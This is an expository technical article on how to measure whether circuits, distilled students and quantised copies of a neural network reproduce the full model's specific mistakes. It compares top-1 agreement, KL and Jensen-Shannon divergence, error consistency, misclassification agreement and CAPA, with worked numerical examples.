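# Measuring Whether a Simplified Model Makes the Same Mistakes as the Full Model

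## Simplified models and why their mistakes matter

A simplified model is a smaller neural network, or part of one, used in place of a larger network called the full model. Engineers build simplified models when the full model costs too much to run, and researchers build them when it is too complicated to understand. Both need to check whether the simplified model behaves like the full model, and they usually do this by measuring accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right.

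Suppose a full model and two simplified models, A and B, each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. A makes its 100 errors on the same questions as the full model and gives the same wrong answers. B's 100 errors all fall on questions that the full model answered correctly. A therefore matches the full model's answer on every question, while B differs from it on 200. Accuracy cannot distinguish A from B because it measures only how many answers are wrong, not which ones, so each error B adds is offset by one it avoids.

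In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image classifiers with human observers and pointed out that two systems may reach similar accuracy by very different strategies. They considered this problem most pressing when both systems get nearly everything right, because their scores can then barely differ.

### Three kinds of stand-in

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. It is meant to explain that behaviour. If a few dozen components are enough to produce it, a person can study them one at a time. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, an early language model, to 26 of its 144 attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another).

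In distillation, engineers train a separate network, the student, to imitate another network, the teacher, usually so that the student can do the teacher's work with less computing power. Distillation is common in industry. Every model in the Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, learned from a teacher, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

A compressed copy is the full model with some of its detail removed. Pruning deletes individual weights (the numbers set during training) or whole blocks of them. Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each in fewer bits. The largest Gemma 3 model takes up 54.0 GB at 16 bits per weight and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. People who install the smaller file expect it to behave like the full model that others have tested. Accuracy alone is poor evidence that it does. In the experiments in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024),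 most quantised copies stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The categories overlap somewhat. Google DeepMind tuned its quantised copies for about 5,000 more steps to match the uncompressed model's probabilities, so these copies are also distilled from the originals.

### Logits, candidates and an example task

Given a text, a language model computes one number, a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, its probability is

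$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

Experimenters who compare models often fix a short list of candidate answers for each item and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. They take the candidate with the highest logit as the model's choice and count an error when it differs from the correct answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used answer letters as candidates for multiple-choice science questions, the integers from 0 to 99 for subtraction, and 14 argument names for completing the documentation of a Python function.

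Their main test was indirect object identification, the skill that Wang and colleagues had studied. A prompt introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops where the recipient's name belongs:

> Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to

The right answer is Sara, the indirect object, and the wrong answer is Courtney, the subject. Only these two names are considered. Without that restriction the result would be less clear, because GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49% and spreads the rest over other words. Comparing just the two names, Wang and colleagues found that the model favoured the correct one on 99.3% of prompts. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. On a fresh set of 100,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors.

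Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit that solves the task by elimination. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the Name Movers, copies whichever name still receives attention into the output.

### How to run a circuit

A circuit normally works with the rest of its network, so experimenters isolate it without removing the other components. They run the network on a prompt, let the circuit's components compute as usual, and replace the activity of every component outside the circuit with some other value. This replacement is called ablation. They then treat the final logits as the circuit's output.

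Zero is a poor replacement value. Later components may rely on the average activity of earlier ones as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each outside component's activity with its average over a set of reference prompts. An average keeps what the reference prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and erases what varies among them, so the choice of prompts determines what is erased. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. Ordinary prompts for the task all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice.

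Resample ablation takes the replacement from a single other prompt. Some studies draw that prompt at random from the task. Zhang and colleagues instead pair each prompt with one built on the same template, again with three different names.

Another option is to learn the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component's activity with the constant that keeps the ablated network's output as close as possible to the full model's. A replacement can do damage by deleting information the network needed, or by inserting information that misleads it, for instance by making the network treat the prompt as a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed, and a well-chosen constant keeps the other kind small. For the median component on the indirect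 object task, the damage with a learned constant was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zeros. Most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore came from the replacement values.

The target used to fit the constant also matters. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), starts each constant at the mean and adjusts it to reduce the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task's data. This rewards correct text, whereas Li and Janson's target rewards matching the full model's answers, including its mistakes.

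The same set of heads can make different mistakes depending on what replaces the ablated components, so a circuit's answers are defined only once the ablation is specified. The remaining components may also change their role. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### How to train a student

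The basic method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An ordinary training label gives only the correct answer, but a trained teacher model assigns a probability to every answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. For example, the teacher is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking the car for a carrot. A student model trained on the full set of probabilities learns which answers the teacher treats as similar.

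Many of these probabilities are too small to affect training. In one example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher assigns a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. They therefore raise the temperature $T$ in the softmax formula for both teacher and student. At $T = 10$, the 3 becomes about a quarter as probable as the 2, and the 7 about an eighth as probable.

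"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. After a correction to a single offset for that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

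Training usually mixes imitation with the true labels. In the notation of Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the student minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises a low probability on the true answer. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are identical. At $\alpha = 1$ the student only imitates the teacher, which Lu and Liu found generally worse than a mixture of the two terms when training language models. Hinton and colleagues had earlier observed that a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and that it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer. The standard loss therefore includes a term that pulls the student away from its teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

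Student models often train on less than the teacher's full set of probabilities. Gemma 3's students trained on 256 sampled logits per token, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its logits at all. Students of such models train on text the teacher has written, which contains the tokens it chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

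### Why wrong answers carry information

When two models both answer "Sara", they may agree only because any competent system would give that answer, however it works inside. A short program that deletes the repeated name and prints the other one would agree with GPT-2 small on 99,116 of the 100,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. But it would reproduce none of the 884 errors, and it would explain nothing about how GPT-2 small arrives at its answers.

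The task gives no reason to answer "Courtney". If a simplified model gives that answer on the prompts where the full model does, and on few others, one possible explanation is that the two models work in the same way. Matching mistakes are more informative when there are more ways to be wrong. In the Python task a model can be wrong in 13 ways, so two models are less likely to give the same wrong argument name by chance. With two names there is only one wrong answer, so the models' mistakes can differ only in which prompts they occur on.

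Wang and colleagues give a direct example of a mistake that reflects a mechanism. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should fail more often when both names occur twice. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they instead added an extra mention of the subject as a control, the share was 0.4%. A system that used the grammar to work out who was giving and who was receiving would probably not fail in this pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model on these prompts.

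Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit cannot explain why the full model failed if the circuit answers correctly in the same case. Such a circuit may have captured a useful part of the computation, but it has left out whatever caused the model's wrong answer.

There are two reasons to be cautious when comparing the models' mistakes. First, many errors are near-ties, where the margin (the gap between the scores of the top answer and the second choice) is so small that a slight disturbance changes the answer. A simplified model can fail to reproduce such an error even if it includes every important part of the mechanism. Second, shared mistakes do not establish a shared method. Geirhos and colleagues treat them as necessary but not sufficient, and give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort differently but always return the same output.

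### When copying mistakes is unwanted

A circuit should reproduce the full model's errors. So should a compressed copy whose users rely on tests of the original. Whether a student should reproduce them depends on its purpose.

If the student only has to do the task well, copying the teacher's errors is harmful. *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (2024) presents a training method intended partly to keep the teacher's wrong predictions from misleading the student. The harm is clearest when the student is more capable than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor. If it always agreed with the supervisor, it would be no more accurate. The students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors, though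 larger students copied fewer.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from generalisation, which is how well the student does on new data. The two can conflict. When teacher and student were identical image networks, giving the student more training data raised its fidelity but lowered its test accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if their predictions differ. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and therefore much more accurate than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

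Stanton and colleagues also list uses in which fidelity is itself the goal. One is distilling an opaque model into a simpler one that people can read, for example to find out what the opaque model has learned about medical diagnosis. Another is transferring a property that engineers have established for the large model, such as well-calibrated uncertainty, to the small one so that they can deploy it safely.

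## Measures of agreement on mistakes

Suppose a full model and a simplified model answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 900 right. Their results fall into four groups:

| | Simplified model right | Simplified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full model right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Full model wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The two models choose the same wrong option on 45 of the 60 questions that both get wrong.

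By contrast, a hypothetical independent model is also 90% accurate, but its errors are unrelated to the full model's, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. On average, it and the full model would both be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10. They would choose the same wrong option on about 3 of those 10.

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the answers of the full and simplified models on item $x$, $y(x)$ is the correct answer, and $n$ is the number of items.

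### Agreement over all items

Top-1 agreement is the share of items on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbb{1}[f(x)=s(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two models in the example agree on 860 + 45 questions, or 90.5%. Stanton and colleagues used this measure for the fidelity of distilled students, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also uses it. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the complementary measure, the share of items on which two models disagree, as particularly popular because it is simple and easy to interpret.

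The main weakness of the agreement rate is that it rises with accuracy. Two models that are both right must agree, so even the independent model would agree with the full model on 81.3% of the questions. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of items, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest, even though neither model is a copy of it.

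Top-1 agreement also gives errors very little weight when they are rare. The 90.5% is an average of the agreement on the full model's 900 correct answers (95.6%) and on its 100 errors (45%), weighted nine to one. On the indirect object task the weighting is more than a hundred to one.

Other measures compare probabilities. If the full model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the simplified model gives it $q_i$, the KL divergence on that item is

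$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and experimenters report the average over items. Two examples from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show what top-1 agreement misses. On a two-option question, models with probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) choose different answers although they are almost identical. Their KL divergence is only 0.0008, using natural logarithms. Models with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) choose the same answer, but one is nearly certain and the other is nearly guessing. Here the KL divergence is 0.62.

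The order of the models matters. With the nearly guessing model as the reference, the figure is 1.57 instead of 0.62. KL divergence becomes infinite if the simplified model gives zero probability to an option that the full model considers possible. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both complications by comparing each model with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

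The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. It is 0.19 between the nearly certain model and the nearly guessing one.

Neither divergence uses the correct answers, so both can be computed when the answers are unknown, but neither can show whether the models differ on successes or on failures. Goel and colleagues point out that accurate models tend to have a low divergence simply because they all put most of their probability on the correct options. The average can also be low even when some answers have changed, because a tiny shift in probability can reverse a near-tie.

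A measure of agreement also depends on which words it compares. Several of the automatic circuit-finding methods that Zhang and colleagues tested minimise the KL divergence over the entire vocabulary. GPT-2 small puts about half its probability on words other than the correct name, so much of that divergence may come from words that are not candidate answers.

### Agreement on the full model's errors

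Zhang and colleagues divide the items by whether the full model is right, and then measure agreement within each group. Correct agreement is the share of the full model's correct answers that the simplified model also gives, and error agreement is the share of its wrong answers that the simplified model repeats exactly:

$$A_{\text{ok}}=\Pr[\,s=f \mid f=y\,] \qquad A_{\text{err}}=\Pr[\,s=f \mid f\neq y\,]$$

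They add a looser measure, the shared failure rate, for which any wrong answer from the simplified model will do:

$$B_{\text{err}}=\Pr[\,s\neq y \mid f\neq y\,]$$

In the example, correct agreement is 95.6% (860/900), error agreement is 45% (45/100) and the shared failure rate is 60% (60/100). The simplified model therefore repeats 45% of the full model's mistakes, makes a different mistake on 15% of those inputs and is right on the other 40%. For the independent model, correct agreement would be 90%, the shared failure rate 10% and error agreement 3.3%. The two simplified models differ by about 9 points on top-1 agreement and by more than 40 points on error agreement.

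When there are only two options, only one is wrong, so two models that are both wrong give the same answer, and error agreement equals the shared failure rate.

Reporting error agreement alone can mislead. On the indirect object task, a simplified model that always named the subject would reproduce all of GPT-2 small's errors, but its correct agreement would be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting error agreement, correct agreement, the gap between them, and the number of prompts used to calculate each agreement figure. The gap alone is not enough because it can shrink either when the simplified model reproduces more of the full model's errors or when it reproduces fewer of its correct answers. If the full model makes no errors on the test, error agreement is undefined.

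None of these figures corrects for chance agreement. A simplified model that makes many errors will share some of them with the full model by chance.

### Error consistency

The usual correction for chance is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's problem was how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. According to a review by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), *Beyond kappa*, many other researchers have since extended the coefficient. Its form is

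$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement observed and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most there could have been. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Negative scores mean less.

Kappa computed directly on the models' answers can still be high just because both models are accurate. Cohen's version estimates chance agreement from how often each model gives each answer, which comes to 25% if the answers are spread evenly over four letters. The independent model agrees with the full model on 81.3% of questions, so its kappa would be 0.75, even though the two have nothing in common except that they are usually right.

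Geirhos and colleagues solved this by replacing each answer with its outcome, right or wrong, before computing kappa. They called the result error consistency. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. For models with accuracies $a_f$ and $a_s$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_f a_s+(1-a_f)(1-a_s)$$

In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is (860 + 60)/1,000 = 0.92 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so error consistency is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. For the independent model it would be 0 on average. On the remaining 8% of items, one model is right and the other is wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports changed answers of this kind for compressed copies.

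*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that error consistency can be interpreted as a probability of copying. If a second model copies the first model's outcome with a certain probability, and is otherwise right or wrong independently at the same overall accuracy, then error consistency equals that probability. The models in the example share as many errors as they would if the simplified model copied the full model's outcome on 56% of questions and was independent on the rest. Nothing in the data shows that copying took place.

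Error consistency has a simple interpretation only when the two models are equally accurate. If exactly one model is perfect, error consistency is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Unequal accuracies also limit which scores are possible, and small samples make the scores noisy.

#### Where the measure came from

Geirhos and colleagues compared the individual responses of image networks and people. They took this idea from the psychologist David Green, who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict how people respond to each stimulus, not only how often they are right.

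The data came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and then chose among 16 categories. One set contained 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average error consistency on this set was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Despite its design, CORnet-S made its mistakes on much the same pictures as ResNet-50, with an error consistency of 0.711 between the two networks.

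The gap between networks and people has since closed for a few models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes and compared their responses with those of ten human observers. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the observers, but only four matched the error consistency that the observers had with one another. Both studies judge models against the agreement between people, which can be well below the theoretical maximum of 1. On the shape-and-texture pictures, two people would score only slightly above 0.3.

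#### Two different wrong answers count as agreement

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. If the correct answer is A, the full model answers B and the simplified model answers C, the item counts as agreement because both models are wrong. If the two models in the example had given different answers on all 60 questions they both got wrong, top-1 agreement would drop from 90.5% to 86% and error agreement from 45% to zero, but error consistency would still be 0.56.

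Some items are hard for almost any system, for example because a picture is blurred or a question is ambiguous, so two models may fail on them for unrelated reasons. This matters little if the goal is to learn whether two systems find the same items difficult, but it matters more if a circuit is supposed to explain a particular wrong answer.

### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compares shared mistakes to wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam. Two students may miss the same question just because it was hard. If they repeatedly choose the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, although the wording could also have misled them both.

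Their first measure, misclassification agreement, is Cohen's kappa computed only on the items that both models get wrong:

$$\mathrm{MA}=\frac{\tilde p_o-\tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e},\qquad \tilde p_e=\sum_i \hat p_i^{\,f}\,\hat p_i^{\,s}$$

Here $\tilde p_o$ is the share of these joint errors on which the models give the same answer, and $\hat p_i^{\,f}$ and $\hat p_i^{\,s}$ are the shares on which the full and simplified models answer $i$. In the example, $\tilde p_o$ is 45/60, or 0.75. $\tilde p_e$ depends on how often each letter occurs among the wrong answers, so the counts alone do not determine it. If each of the four letters occurs equally often, $\tilde p_e$ is 0.25 and misclassification agreement is 0.67.

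That baseline is slightly too low for multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers exclude the correct option, so two wrong models guessing among the other three would match a third of the time, not a quarter. The independent model would therefore score about 0.11 instead of 0. The measure is uninformative on two-option questions because two wrong answers are always the same. The score is then always 1, or undefined if all the joint errors have the same label.

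Misclassification agreement also discards every item that either model gets right. A simplified model could get right 97 of the 100 items the full model gets wrong, repeat the full model's answers on the other three, and still score 1, provided that those three answers were not all the same label. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use it alongside error consistency and note that it is not very informative for clear pictures because there are so few errors.

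The other measure that Xu and colleagues propose, class-level error similarity, does not compare individual items at all. It asks whether two models confuse the same categories. For every true class $i$, such as bears, an experimenter counts the wrong labels that each model gives and converts the counts into proportions $\hat\pi_i^{\,f}$ and $\hat\pi_i^{\,s}$, after adding a small constant so that no label has a probability of zero. The distance between the models is

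$$\mathrm{CLED}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{JSD}(\hat\pi_i^{\,f},\hat\pi_i^{\,s})$$

where $w_i$ is essentially the number of errors that the two models make on class $i$. The similarity score is $1/(1+\mathrm{CLED})$, so it is 1 when the patterns of confusion are identical.

Suppose a full model mistakes 10 of 100 bears for cats, and the simplified model mistakes 10 other bears for cats. Error agreement is zero and error consistency is −0.11, but class-level error similarity is 1 because both models confuse bears with cats equally often. Researchers can compute this measure from each model's confusion matrix alone, so they can apply it to old results for which nobody kept the individual answers, or to models tested on different pictures. The weights are counts, not proportions, so the distance grows with the number of errors, and scores from tests of very different sizes are hard to compare.

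Class-level error similarity isn't meaningful for the 1,000 questions because the option letters only mark positions, and the options could be listed in any order. "Often answers B when the answer is C" describes a confusion only if B and C mean the same thing in every question.

In experiments on images and videos, Xu and colleagues found that both measures correlated strongly with the similarity of models' internal activity, and that the correlation was stronger for misclassification agreement. This is some evidence that which wrong answer a model gives reflects how it works inside, though a correlation across many pairs of models does not prove that any particular pair with similar mistakes works similarly inside.

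### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Goel and colleagues developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. It has the same form as error consistency, but it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can use the models' probabilities.

The derivation begins with the observed agreement. Imagine drawing one answer from each model according to its probabilities. The chance that both draws give option $i$ is $p_i q_i$, so the chance that they match is the sum of these products. Averaged over all items, this is

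$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_i p_i(x)\,q_i(x)$$

The agreement expected by chance comes from two imaginary models that are as good as the real ones but otherwise unrelated. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the average probabilities that the full and simplified models give to the correct option. The imaginary models give the correct option these probabilities on every question, and divide the rest equally among the wrong options. They both choose the correct option with probability $\bar p\,\bar q$. They both choose some wrong option with probability $(1-\bar p)(1-\bar q)$, and if the question has $k$ options, their wrong choices coincide one time in $k-1$. When every question has the same number of options, the result is

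$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p\,\bar q+\frac{(1-\bar p)(1-\bar q)}{k-1}$$

If the number varies, $1/(k-1)$ becomes its average over the questions. CAPA is then

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}$$

When only the answers are available, each model's chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. The observed agreement is then the top-1 agreement, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the accuracies. In the example, $c^{p}_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.905 and $c^{p}_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. CAPA is therefore 0.49, a little below the error consistency of 0.56. If the two models had given different wrong answers on all 60 questions they both missed, CAPA would fall to 0.25.

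When only the models' answers are available, CAPA and error consistency are equal on two-option questions. There is only one wrong option, so two models that are both wrong must agree, which makes the observed agreement the same for both measures. The chance terms are also equal because the factor $k-1$ is 1. For free-text answers, where the possible mistakes are practically unlimited, Goel and colleagues set the chance of matching mistakes to zero, leaving only the product of the accuracies in the chance term.

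The assumption that wrong options are equally attractive is a simplification. Test writers try to include tempting wrong answers, and models that tend to pick them will make the same wrong choice more often than one time in $k-1$. Two models can therefore have a positive CAPA score even if they share nothing but a tendency to pick the same tempting options.

#### A perfect copy can score below 1

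The version of CAPA that uses probabilities is awkward for checking a copy because it can be low even when both models choose the same answers, if their confidence differs. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that each have two options. One model gives the options probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on the first question and (0.8, 0.2) on the second, and the other gives (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The first option is correct on the first question and the second option on the second. Both models choose the first option each time, so error consistency is 1, but CAPA is 0.21.

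If the same formula compares the first model with an exact copy of itself, the score is 0.49, because two answers drawn from the same probabilities do not always match. A copy that always chose the original's most likely option with complete certainty would score higher, at 0.70. KL divergence instead favors the exact copy, since it is zero for that copy and infinite for the overconfident one.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that identical models score below 1, but do not consider this a problem for comparing models that differ anyway. A simplified model is meant to match the full model exactly, so it is safer to compute CAPA on the answers alone and use KL divergence for the probabilities.

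### Why the full model should be the reference

Error consistency, misclassification agreement and CAPA are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two models does not change the score. This is reasonable for comparing two people or two companies' language models, where neither is a standard for the other. But a simplified model is supposed to match the full model, and a symmetric score does not distinguish between failing by not repeating the full model's errors and failing by making new ones.

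Models C and D are two other simplified versions of the same full model, which again makes 100 errors on 1,000 four-option questions. Model C repeats all 100 errors exactly but adds 90 of its own. Model D repeats 50 of the errors, corrects the other 50 and adds none.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Error agreement | 100% | 50% |
| Error consistency | 0.64 | 0.64 |
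| CAPA (answers only) | 0.66 | 0.65 |

C and D score almost the same on the symmetric measures, but a researcher would want to treat them differently. If they were circuits, D would probably lack a component that causes half the full model's errors. C would seem to contain what causes the errors but lack something the full model needs for its correct answers.

Conditioning on the full model's errors also keeps the test items fixed. Zhang and colleagues recommend sorting the prompts once, by whether the full model is right, and using the same two groups for every circuit, size and ablation. Misclassification agreement cannot use a fixed set because it is computed on the items both models get wrong, which change with each simplified model.

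The main argument for the symmetric measures is that they correct for chance, while error agreement does not. Comparing error agreement with a simple baseline provides much of that correction. If a simplified model with accuracy $a_s$ made its errors independently and chose evenly among the wrong options, its expected error agreement would be $(1-a_s)/(k-1)$. This is 6.3% for C and 1.7% for D, so chance explains little of either score. The baseline is probably too low in practice, because hard questions and plausible wrong options lead unrelated models to make the same mistakes. Measuring the error agreement of a comparison model, such as a control student trained without the teacher, gives a better baseline than any formula.

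### Which measure answers which question

The last two columns give the scores for the simplified model and the independent model on the 1,000 questions. The misclassification agreement scores are calculated on the assumption that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

| Question | Measure | Simplified model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do the models give the same answer? | Top-1 agreement | 90.5% | 81.3% |
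| How far do the simplified model's probabilities depart from the full model's? | KL divergence | needs probabilities | needs probabilities |
| How far apart are the probabilities when neither model is the reference? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | needs probabilities | needs probabilities |
| How many of the full model's correct answers survive? | Correct agreement | 95.6% | 90% |
| How many of the full model's errors does the simplified model repeat exactly? | Error agreement | 45% | 3.3% |
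| On how many of the full model's errors does the simplified model also fail? | Shared failure rate | 60% | 10% |
| Do the models fail on the same items more often than chance predicts? | Error consistency | 0.56 | 0 |
| When both models fail, do they choose the same wrong answer? | Misclassification agreement | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Do the models confuse the same categories, even on different items? | Class-level error similarity | needs fixed categories | needs fixed categories |
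| Do the models give the same answers, wrong ones included, more often than their accuracies predict? | CAPA (answers only) | 0.49 | 0 |

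## Chance, unequal accuracy and small samples

On the 1,000 example questions, the simplified model's error consistency (kappa computed on right-or-wrong outcomes) is 0.56. Whether that is high or low depends on how accurate the two models are, how many questions they answered, and how closely a second run of the full model would match the first.

### The copying model

Klein and colleagues interpret error consistency as the probability that one model copies the other's outcome. To see why, suppose both models have accuracy $a$, and the second copies the first's outcome with probability $p$ and is otherwise right or wrong independently.

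Copied outcomes always match. Independent outcomes match only by chance, at the rate $c_{\text{exp}}=a^2+(1-a)^2$. The observed agreement is therefore

$$c_{\text{obs}}=p+(1-p)\,c_{\text{exp}}$$

Subtracting $c_{\text{exp}}$ leaves $p(1-c_{\text{exp}})$. Kappa then divides by $1-c_{\text{exp}}$, which leaves $p$.

In the example, both models are 90% accurate and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. Copying produces 556 matches, and chance produces about 364 more among the other 444 questions. The total is 920, the number of questions on which both models were right or both were wrong.

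### When one model is more accurate

If the two accuracies differ, kappa equals $p$ multiplied by a correction factor $m$. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the general formula that Klein and colleagues derive becomes

$$\kappa=p\,m,\qquad m=\frac{2a_f(1-a_f)}{a_f(1-a_s)+a_s(1-a_f)}$$

where $a_f$ and $a_s$ are the measured accuracies of the full and simplified models. The factor is 1 when the accuracies are equal. It is also 1 when the full model gets exactly half the items right, however accurate the simplified model is. For this reason Klein and colleagues advise anyone comparing several networks with people to choose pictures that people get right half the time.

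Dividing kappa by $m$ recovers $p$, which here equals the shared failure rate minus the rate at which the simplified model fails on items the full model gets right. In the example, that is 60% minus 4.4%, or 55.6%. The correction also separates models C and D from the previous section, which both scored 0.64. $p$ is 0.90 for C, which added errors, and 0.50 for D, which removed them. The formula distinguishes them because it treats the full model as the one being copied, so swapping the roles changes $m$.

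Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. Suppose the full model is 90% accurate and the simplified model 99%, so that they make 100 and 10 errors on 1,000 items. The best possible match puts all 10 errors among the 100. The models then agree on 910 items, and chance agreement is 0.892, so

$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{0.910-0.892}{1-0.892}\approx 0.17$$

The lowest possible value is about −0.02. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares models with their quantised copies, explains why the range is so narrow. The share of items both models get right cannot be higher than the lower of the two accuracies, or lower than the sum of the accuracies minus 1. Here, that share must be between 89% and 90%.

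The next table applies the same calculation to simplified models that remove some of the full model's 100 errors and add none.

| Errors kept | Accuracy | Error consistency | Copying probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 97.5% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Every score in the third column is the highest possible at that accuracy. A simplified model that removes errors therefore gets a low error consistency even if the full model also makes all of its remaining mistakes. A model that is 90% accurate can get the same score of 0.17 by sharing about 25 of the full model's 100 errors and making 75 new ones. Correct agreement distinguishes the two, because it is 100% for the first model and about 92% for the second.

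Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give an upper limit that depends only on the accuracy gap $d$:

$$\kappa\le\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

If two models' accuracies differ by 9 points, their kappa can be at most 0.82, and it can reach that limit only if the accuracies are 45.5% and 54.5%. The same gap lowers the maximum kappa much more when both accuracies are near 100%.

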